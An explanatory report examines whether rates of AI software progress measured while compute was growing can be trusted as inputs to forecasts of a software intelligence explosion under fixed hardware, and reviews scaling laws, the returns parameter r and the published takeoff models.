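# Is software progress measured at fixed compute a reliable input to AI takeoff forecasts?

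## What is software progress, and what does "at fixed compute" mean?

Software progress is improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods rather than more computation. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the computation needed to train a model of the same ability falls each year. Published estimates run to several-fold a year. Forecasters use this rate as an input, often an important one, when they estimate how quickly AI might go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. The estimates come from years when developers were also multiplying the computation they used for their models, but in some of the fastest scenarios the stock of computers has stopped growing.

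### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, over a very large number of examples. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. A standard approximation for language models, used in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

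A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures its error at this task. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so lower is better.

Loss falls in a regular way as compute rises. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when a developer divides a compute budget sensibly between a bigger model and more text, loss follows a power law. A common way to write such a scaling law is

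L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent α is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small Transformers (the network design behind nearly all current language models) and fitted a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

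On a log-log chart, the loss above the floor forms a nearly straight line, and α sets its slope. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. A line that fits well between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP is some evidence about 10^23 FLOP, but applying it there is still extrapolation.

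Pretraining loss is also only a stand-in for what people want from a model, such as the ability to write working code or solve a maths problem, which also depends on what developers do after pretraining. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) acknowledges that loss has no value in itself. Loss gets so much attention because it has the cleanest data.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

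Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as improvements in algorithms or data that reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. One example is the field's move from LSTMs, an older network design that processes text one token at a time, to Transformers. Filtering the training data also counts if the model learns more per FLOP from the filtered text.

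The compute-equivalent gain measures the size of such an improvement. If the old method needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new method needs 10^22, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used the measure to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They found that, for most of the techniques they surveyed, getting the same improvement from training alone would have taken more than five times as much compute.

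Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A developer who adopts the new method and still trains with 3 × 10^22 FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount the old method would have needed to do as well. If the developer also uses four times as much compute, effective compute becomes twelve times what it was at the start. Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number, which is convenient for forecasters. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) builds a forecasting framework around this measure.

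The multiplication relies on the unstated assumption that the gain is still 3 after the run has become four times larger. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption in the main statistical model behind their estimate. They take a scaling law and replace the real number of parameters and amount of text with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The gain in their main model therefore depends on the date, not on the size of the run.

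### Parallel lines and diverging lines

On a chart of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, models that share a method but differ in compute lie along a rising line. In the simplest picture, a better method shifts the whole line to the left, parallel to the old one. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the compute-equivalent gain, and it is the same at every level of compute. Such an improvement is called scale-independent. Forethought notes that if researchers somehow knew in advance that an improvement was of this type, one test at any scale would be enough to measure its gain.

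In the other picture, the new line is steeper. The two lines may nearly touch at the left of the chart, where runs are small, and then separate, so the gain depends on the size of the run. Forethought illustrates this with a method worth a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. An improvement like this is scale-dependent. An improvement is also scale-dependent if the new line is flatter than the old one, in which case the gain shrinks as runs grow.

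Gundlach and colleagues found both diverging and nearly parallel lines in their experiments. Their LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as their Transformers to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. They also built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four refinements that the field had adopted since 2017. Its fitted exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version, so those lines are nearly parallel. The experiments show that the lines can diverge, but all the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so it remains open how far the lines keep diverging at modern scales.

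If the old and new methods have scaling exponents a and b and the same loss floor, setting their losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute. The gain is constant when a equals b. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, which gives a power of about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

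Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, whereas earlier work used a single multiplier. They also show how much the gain can depend on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. One example is a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The models get larger over the series, but the algorithm doesn't change. Measured against an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63% a year, while against an ordinary Transformer it stays at 2.

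### Three things that can stay fixed

"Fixed compute" is ambiguous because "fixed" can refer to at least three different things in discussions of AI progress: a level of performance, the compute budget of a single training run, or the total stock of hardware.

Most published rates of software progress hold performance fixed. The researcher picks a loss or a test score, finds models of different dates that reached it, and calculates how fast the required compute fell. Ho and colleagues applied a statistical version of this method to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given threshold had halved about every eight months. Epoch AI calls a simpler variant the "lines on a graph" approach. Neither approach holds compute constant. The old and new models used different amounts, and the field's budgets were rising every year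 while both were developed.

Measuring software progress at a fixed training budget means asking how much better a run of, say, 10^18 FLOP does with today's methods than with those of 2017. This gives the same answer as measuring at fixed performance when improvements are scale-independent, but the answers can differ greatly when improvements are scale-dependent. With Forethought's hypothetical method, a developer who never trains above 10^15 FLOP gets a factor of 2 on the first day and nothing afterwards, while a developer whose runs grow to 10^25 FLOP sees the factor rise to 1,000. An observer who followed only the second developer and attributed every gain to the passing of time would mistake the effects of one invention for years of rapid software progress.

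Gains at fixed performance can also differ from gains on a fixed compute budget without any new network design. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, which reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't advance the frontier. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of its training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain at fixed performance, excluding the compute used to train BERT. But a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP can't use distillation to get a better model out of another 10^25 FLOP, since there is no better model to copy.

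Fixed compute can also mean fixed total hardware, where the number and quality of computers stop increasing for a company or the whole field, and the question is how fast its software keeps improving. This limits research as well as training, because the same machines have to handle both the final training runs and the experiments that test researchers' ideas. Once AI systems do the research, they have to run on those machines too.

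A developer with a fixed stock of hardware can still do somewhat larger training runs by taking machines away from experiments or training for longer, although frontier runs can already take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). But fixed hardware is also a stricter condition than a fixed training budget, because someone who trains a 10^18-FLOP model today can use recipes that other people worked out on much bigger machines. The historical record of improvement at a fixed training budget therefore comes from a field with growing hardware. Even a good figure for how much a 10^18-FLOP run improved between 2017 and 2025 would not show how much it would have improved if every laboratory had been stuck with its 2017 computers.

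### Takeoff and the software intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, though definitions vary in detail. Davidson, for example, measures it as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI improving AI software while total hardware stays fixed. Better systems do more and better research, which produces still better systems. Progress speeds up as long as each improvement adds enough research capacity to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one, a condition forecasters write as r > 1. Chan and colleagues focus on this route because a company can use improved software almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to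 build. They assume a roughly constant stock of compute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses an older name, "software-only singularity", which it credits to Davidson, for runaway growth under a fixed stock of compute.

The forecasts need a rate of software progress at fixed total hardware, but researchers have mostly measured a rate at fixed performance. They did so during a period when the training compute of notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year, by an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, acknowledge that some of the gains credited to research may have come from rising compute, or may have been possible only because of it. In that case, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. Forecasts that use the measured rate therefore depend on how much of it would remain at fixed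 compute.

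## How does the rate of software progress enter a takeoff forecast?

Most quantitative takeoff forecasts use an equation that economists developed to describe research. It relates how fast a technology improves to how much research goes into it and how far the technology has already come. The measured rate of software progress helps set the equation's most important parameter. Forecasters then run the equation forward with AI systems as the researchers and, in the software-only case, with no new computers.

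### The research production function

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the version that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, for example how many hours of human-quality research a company can get from a fixed amount of computation. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles daily progress. If λ is below 1, progress less than doubles because the researchers partly get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

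Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, g_A:

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose that software has been improving by a steady percentage each year, and that research effort has been growing by a steady percentage too. The left side is then constant, so the right side has to be constant as well, which means that R^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore

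r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

This ratio, the returns to software R&D, is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Under steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so a forecaster can use either. The formula is convenient because forecasters can apply it with only two growth rates, without knowing λ or β separately.

### When AI does the research

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting that into the growth equation leaves

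g_A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If r > 1, that is, if λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r < 1, each doubling takes longer. If r = 1, software grows exponentially at a constant rate. Under the equation with r > 1, software becomes infinite in a finite time, so forecasters who simulate it usually add a ceiling.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold by measuring progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers, which two researchers write in 1.5 months. The third takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers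 write in a little over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. The first case corresponds to an r of about 1.7 and the second to about 0.6.

Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson also work through a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. With r at 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

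Both calculations set λ to 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With r at 3, that factor is 0.63 if λ is 1 but 0.87 if λ is 0.3. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but λ strongly affects how quickly it does.

### Where the measured rate goes in

The historical rate of software progress is g_A, the numerator of r. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so doublings per year are a convenient unit. Ho and colleagues found an eight-month halving time for language models, which is 1.5 doublings a year. If research effort had doubled once a year over the same period, r would be 1.5. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which gives an r from 2.4 down to 0.86 under the same assumption about effort. The statistical uncertainty in the rate could therefore put r on either side of the threshold, even before accounting for the contribution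 of growing compute.

A percentage error in the logarithm of the rate produces the same percentage error in r. Suppose a field's software improved threefold a year while its stock of computers was growing, but the same researchers would have improved it only twofold a year with a fixed stock. The logarithm of 2 is 63% of the logarithm of 3, so an estimated r of 1.4 would fall to 0.88.

The denominator can be wrong too. Researchers usually estimate g_R from the number of people publishing in a field, which does not capture changes in how skilled those people are or how long they work. It also omits the computers they use for experiments, so the computers' contribution is attributed to the people.

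### Published estimates of r

Epoch AI estimated r for five kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure the gain in playing strength from each update. Epoch converted those gains into equivalent increases in computing time and compared them with the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes. Epoch estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is just under the threshold but doesn't rule out a value above it. Unusually, Epoch measured effort by the number of computational tests, so the estimate reflects returns to experiments more than returns to people.

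For the other four areas, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of authors publishing relevant work. It started from a deliberately vague prior for r and updated it on that single data point. Eth and Davidson report Epoch's central estimates as 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for logical satisfiability solvers. All four exceed 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. For image recognition, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was 0.8 to 2.4.

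Later forecasts have started from the image-recognition figure, which doesn't quite measure the quantity the threshold depends on. In the argument for r > 1, A is the number of AI researchers that a given set of machines can run. The image-recognition data instead describe how much compute it takes to train a model, and Epoch AI warns that the r = 1 line is less meaningful there. Epoch also noted that hardware and software had improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware let researchers explore more complex ideas. It concluded that its estimates were consistent with a software-only singularity but not strong evidence for one.

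Eth and Davidson had much thinner evidence for language models, which matter most here. They cite a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch that suggested r was at least as high as for image recognition. As an outside check, they also look at algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which would put r around 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

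Eth and Davidson's own estimate starts from these figures and adds two upward corrections. Techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Better software also makes models more capable as well as more efficient, which might double r again. With these corrections, their best guess is roughly 1 to 4. They then reduce it to roughly 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be constant, with lower values if progress needs large experiments and higher ones if prompting and similar methods can yield large gains.

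The factor of two in the cut is a judgement with no calculation behind it. It is decisive because the middle of the range from 0.5 to 2 is exactly 1 on a logarithmic scale. Eth and Davidson still consider a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and people don't intervene, but say that nobody can be confident either way.

### From r to a forecast

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) turns this into a simulation. The simulation starts when a company gets AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds compute constant from then on. It uses the rule above to calculate how long each doubling of software takes, and repeats this many times with parameters drawn at random from assumed ranges.

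The paper's derivation of r takes six steps:

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | Starting value | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
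| Returns get worse as software matures, to 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The two steps that deal with hardware lower r from 4 to 1.7. The factor of 9/16 is the only explicit correction for scale, and it comes from comparing two studies of image classifiers. OpenAI measured efficiency on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, at a fixed level of capability and found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with 9 months in the estimate behind the starting value of 1.4. Forethought applies this correction to whatever kind of AI ends up doing research. Without it, the same procedure would give a final r of about 2.1.

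Forethought doesn't claim much precision for the result. It draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1.2. About 60% of the distribution lies above 1, which gives the paper's 60% chance that progress at first accelerates. That chance is sensitive to errors in the historical rate. Halving every value of r would lower it to about 27%, and doubling every value would raise it to about 90%.

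The other important input is the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves on the day the AI researchers start work, compared with 2020–2024. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. This is much smaller than the 900-fold rise in available research labour because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and have to share the same machines for experiments. A simple formula that accounts for both limits gives a 15-fold speed-up. Most of the paper's other methods give between 5-fold and 28-fold, but Forethought chose a lower median because earlier, weaker AI systems may already have made the easy improvements.

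Two of those other estimates come from a survey of five researchers at AI companies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which draws on the same survey, quotes its question. Respondents were told to imagine compute "basically increasing at the rate it's been increasing over the last several years" while they received their army of AI copies. So part of the evidence for the speed-up at fixed compute comes from respondents who were asked to imagine growing compute.

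The historical rate is also the baseline that the speed-up multiplies. Forethought starts with training efficiency doubling every eight or nine months, and shortens that to six to allow for techniques applied after training. It then shortens six months to three, arguing that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings of the number of AI researchers. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. If the true starting point were six months rather than three, every doubling in the simulation would take twice as long. An overestimate of the historical rate therefore makes the simulated explosion both more likely to accelerate and faster from the start.

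Finally, Forethought assumes that when full automation arrives, software can still improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 before it reaches a ceiling, the limit of what any algorithm could do with the same compute. The lower part of that range is based on the human brain, which learns with roughly 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, compared with an assumed 10^28 for training the first AI that can fully automate research. The rest is based on a series of guesses about how far the brain's learning falls short of the limit. In the simulation, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after only a sixth of those doublings. In the median case, progress accelerates mildly for a short period, then slows down over a long one.

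Forethought concludes that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress gets compressed into one year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. The paper attributes half of past overall progress to hardware, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software improvement.

One variant of the model shows how these results respond to r. It simulates a gradual approach to full automation, with a median r of 1.7 and a somewhat more distant ceiling. The chance of three years of progress in one year rose only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years rose from 17% to 32%. Moderate outcomes seem to depend largely on the initial speed-up. Extreme outcomes depend more on r staying above 1 for a long time, so they are more sensitive to errors in the measured rate.

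### Forecasts that use the rate differently

The takeoff supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development published in April 2025, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a series of milestones, from a system that codes as well as the best human engineer to one far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help, with fixed hardware and no increase in training compute. They then divide that time by how much the AI systems available at that point would speed up the work. The median human-only times for the three steps are about 4, 19 and 95 years, but the speed-up grows from 5-fold to 2,000-fold, so the median time for all three steps together is about one year.

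No published rate of software progress sets these times. They rest mainly on judgement about what each step would require, according to the forecast's disclaimer. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask directly about fixed hardware, so at least formally they avoid applying a rate measured while hardware was growing. But their intuitions still draw on past progress. To justify the guess that the first step might take years if it needs new science, they write "just look at the past decade of progress", and compute grew enormously during that decade.

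A version of r appears in the second step, because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of cumulative human effort multiplies the value of the AI's work by a fixed amount. They suppose that automating the median researcher at a leading company takes ten years of human research, and that matching the best one takes five more. That implies an r of about 4 and a further 19 years of human research to reach the next milestone. Doubling the five-year guess to ten lowers r to about 2.3 and roughly triples the time to the next milestone, to 60 years.

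Kokotajlo and Lifland's r of 4 is much higher than the 1.2 in Davidson's later work, and they attribute the difference mainly to how software gains are measured. Davidson's figures mostly measure "down", meaning at fixed performance. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to measure "up", by asking how much compute an old method would need to match a new result. They suspect this could give a far larger figure, because some old methods may scale badly or never match the new result. Davidson doubles r to account for capability gains, but they think this adjustment is too small. They report that Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics of a software-only explosion, put r near or below 1 once experiments and data count as inputs, and expect software efficiency to improve less than tenfold before the explosion fades. These forecasters disagree mostly because they apply different corrections to the record of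 software efficiency.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the AI 2027 approach with a single model of the whole path from current AI to superintelligence. It emphasizes research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. In this model, a project with unlimited automated coding eventually runs short of compute for experiments, and better taste helps by getting more progress from each experiment.

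Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a project can run. Suppose that taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. On fixed hardware, effective compute rises only when software improves, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(m−β), and progress accelerates through taste alone if m is greater than β. The condition for a runaway loop therefore has the same form as before, but the numerator of the ratio is now m, which measures how quickly better software improves taste. This makes the forecast less dependent on g_A, but it still needs an estimate of β, and the obvious source is a record of how software responded to past research effort.

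With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Project model gives a 26% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% after considering factors outside the model, such as AI improving hardware production. Kokotajlo, the other forecaster, says he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when automation arrives. The model can include growth in the company's compute supply, unlike the Forethought simulation.

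GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, covers the wider economy and builds on Davidson's 2023 framework. Both models use the type of equation described above to turn research inputs into software efficiency. A given software improvement then multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale of training. The important difference, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, is that GATE makes research effort depend on how much of the world's output investors put into research. Better software doesn't automatically mean more researchers, so the feedback is weaker and the takeoff less aggressive.

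By default, GATE also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, whereas Davidson's default cap is 10^12 times. At the historical eight-month halving time, GATE's cap allows about nine years of software progress and Davidson's allows about 27. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low. A low cap limits how much an overestimated r can distort the forecast, because the explosion reaches the cap early.

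Updating Davidson's 2023 framework also shows roughly how much the input rates affect the forecast date of advanced AI, though not the speed of takeoff. With his original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than he had assumed, and AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

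*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, and its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency improves between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035. Because compute keeps growing in this forecast, the rate of software progress is applied under conditions similar to those in which researchers measured it.

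## How fast has software improved, and can the record separate it from hardware growth?

For language models, central estimates of the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given ability range from about 3-fold to almost 60-fold. Researchers inferred these rates from the release dates, training compute and performance of models that other people had trained. Because developers improved their methods and used more compute at the same time, the record doesn't directly show which gains came from which cause.

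### Tracking the cheapest model

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI pioneered this kind of measurement for neural networks in 2020. They re-implemented later open-source models and measured how little compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The "lines on a graph" approach extends the idea to any level of performance. Researchers keep only the models that reached a given level with less compute than every earlier one, and fit a line to the logarithm of compute against the date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 as a check on their main estimate. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a language model from 2019, halved every 14.9 months. The halving time was 5.9 months for GPT-2, from the same year, and 6.9 months for the later and larger Gopher. These rates range from a 1.7-fold to a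 4.1-fold reduction a year. They chose not to rely on the method because the estimated rate depends so much on the reference model.

The fastest headline rate comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks, produced by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The data cover models from 2023 to 2025. Scher set a threshold at every fifth point on the index and fitted a separate line to the models that reached each threshold with the least training compute. The median reduction in the compute needed was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to thresholds with more data was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

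Estimates for individual thresholds ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The largest comes from a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach, using a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, and it is implausible that the field's algorithms improved tenfold in that week. Scher therefore repeated the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that critics also considered wasteful. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the overall result doesn't depend on these outliers. Taking other studies into account as well, Scher estimates 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

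Readers of the post raised other objections that are harder to test. Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them for the benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which uses compute that doesn't count as training. One critic's forecast for the following year nevertheless implied a 13-fold fall in the compute needed for a given index score, though the critic warned that the index exaggerates real progress.

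Scher states that the post measures catch-up, meaning how soon someone can repeat an existing achievement with less compute. Takeoff forecasts depend on progress at the frontier, where nobody has yet reached the next level of ability. Catching up can be faster because the follower knows the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's model. But software progress could also be faster at the frontier, where extra compute may add little and better algorithms may therefore matter a lot.

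### Fitting a statistical model

Comparing only the models that needed the least compute discards most of the data. The alternative is to fit every model in the dataset with an equation that relates performance to compute and date. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in 2022. Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models, where they had enough information on about 231 models. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or Penn Treebank, a standard language dataset.

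"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested about 90 versions of its scaling-law equation and judged them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

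Epoch AI has since recalculated the estimate with updated data and now lists it as 3-fold a year, with a wider 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The compute requirement halves about every 20 months at the bottom of that range and every two months at the top.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, moved from text prediction to the tests that people use to compare modern models. Any one benchmark is useful only for a year or two, because older models all fail it and newer ones all pass. The team put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to compute:

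capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the training recipe, meaning the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models whose developer changed the size but not the recipe. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

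The result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family gives a 4-fold reduction a year, the original LLaMA family 5-fold and LLaMA 3.1 about 20-fold. With statistical uncertainty, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The team had doubts about the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. Using the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models raised the central estimate from 6-fold to 9-fold.

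They also tried the cheapest-model method, which gave reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold depending on the capability level. The median was about 10-fold, but they consider the method unreliable. They point out that GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute, which a careless version of the method would count as an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, a year.

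Epoch AI also lists a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) of 3-fold a year, with an interval from 2-fold to 40-fold.

| Study | Technique | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | Cheapest model | 1.7× | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (text prediction, 2012–2023) | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× (95% interval) |
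| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (benchmarks) | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (benchmarks) | Cheapest model | 10× (median) | 2–400× across capability levels |
| Scher, 2025 (benchmarks, 2023–2025) | Cheapest model | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2–200× (80% interval around a judgement of 20×) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× (95% interval) |

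All the language-model figures mainly reflect pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use for later training. According to Epoch AI, the main estimate of a yearly rate for later training is an informal figure from Anthropic, also 3-fold, given without any reasoning. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that early reasoning models were equivalent to about a 10-fold efficiency gain on science and maths benchmarks, but that result covers one change in method and is little evidence of how often such changes occur.

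### Why steady growth hides the cause

Even a perfectly measured series of models would leave a basic ambiguity. Let A be software efficiency compared with some old reference algorithm, and suppose that it depends on both the date t and the training compute C:

A = e^(gt) × C^γ

The rate g describes how fast efficiency would improve if training runs stayed the same size. The exponent γ describes how much more the new methods are worth in larger runs. If γ is zero, all improvements are scale-independent. Now suppose that compute at the frontier grows at a steady rate h, so that C = C₀ × e^(ht). Substituting this into the first equation gives

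A = C₀^γ × e^((g + γh)t)

Efficiency measured across frontier models therefore grows at the rate g + γh. A forecast that holds compute fixed needs only g, because h is then zero.

The difference can be large. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, h is about 1.4. Suppose that measured efficiency improves threefold a year. The rate at fixed compute then depends on γ:

| γ | Measured improvement while compute grows fourfold a year | Improvement a year at fixed compute |
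|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 3× |
| 0.25 | 3× | 2.1× |
| 0.5 | 3× | 1.5× |
| 0.78 | 3× | None |

Researchers can't determine from the series alone which row is right. Lowering γ by d and raising g by d × h leaves the sum g + γh unchanged. The constant C₀^γ does change, but researchers have to estimate it from the same data, so it doesn't help separate g from γ. More years of data only make the estimate of the sum more precise. To estimate g and γ separately, researchers need models of different sizes from the same date, or a period when compute grew at a different rate than usual.

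In this simple model, the cheapest-model method avoids the problem if it follows one level of ability. Keeping ability constant means that e^(gt) × C^(1+γ) stays constant, so the required compute falls at the rate g/(1+γ), which does not depend on h. But researchers rarely have a long series at one level. In Scher's data, for example, no threshold of 30 or more has a series longer than nine months, because the first models to reach those thresholds came out in December 2024 or later. An overall rate therefore averages over levels that rise with the frontier. If the savings come from a one-time switch to a method that scales better, they are greater at higher levels, so the growth of compute affects the average.

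The dataset behind the 2024 estimate includes small models as well as large ones, covering more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. But Ho and colleagues warn that the contributions of better algorithms and larger runs are hard to separate because developers introduced them together. They tested versions of the equation in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time, so that newer methods could be worth more in larger runs. These versions predicted models left out of the fit about as well as the preferred version, which has fixed exponents.

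In the 2024 paper, compounding the fixed-exponent estimate from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms were worth about 22,000 times more compute, while compute itself grew about a million-fold. But the dataset contains no direct example of a gain of even 10,000-fold. According to the paper, some recent innovations may bring little or no benefit in much smaller runs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the total gain could be as low as 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP.

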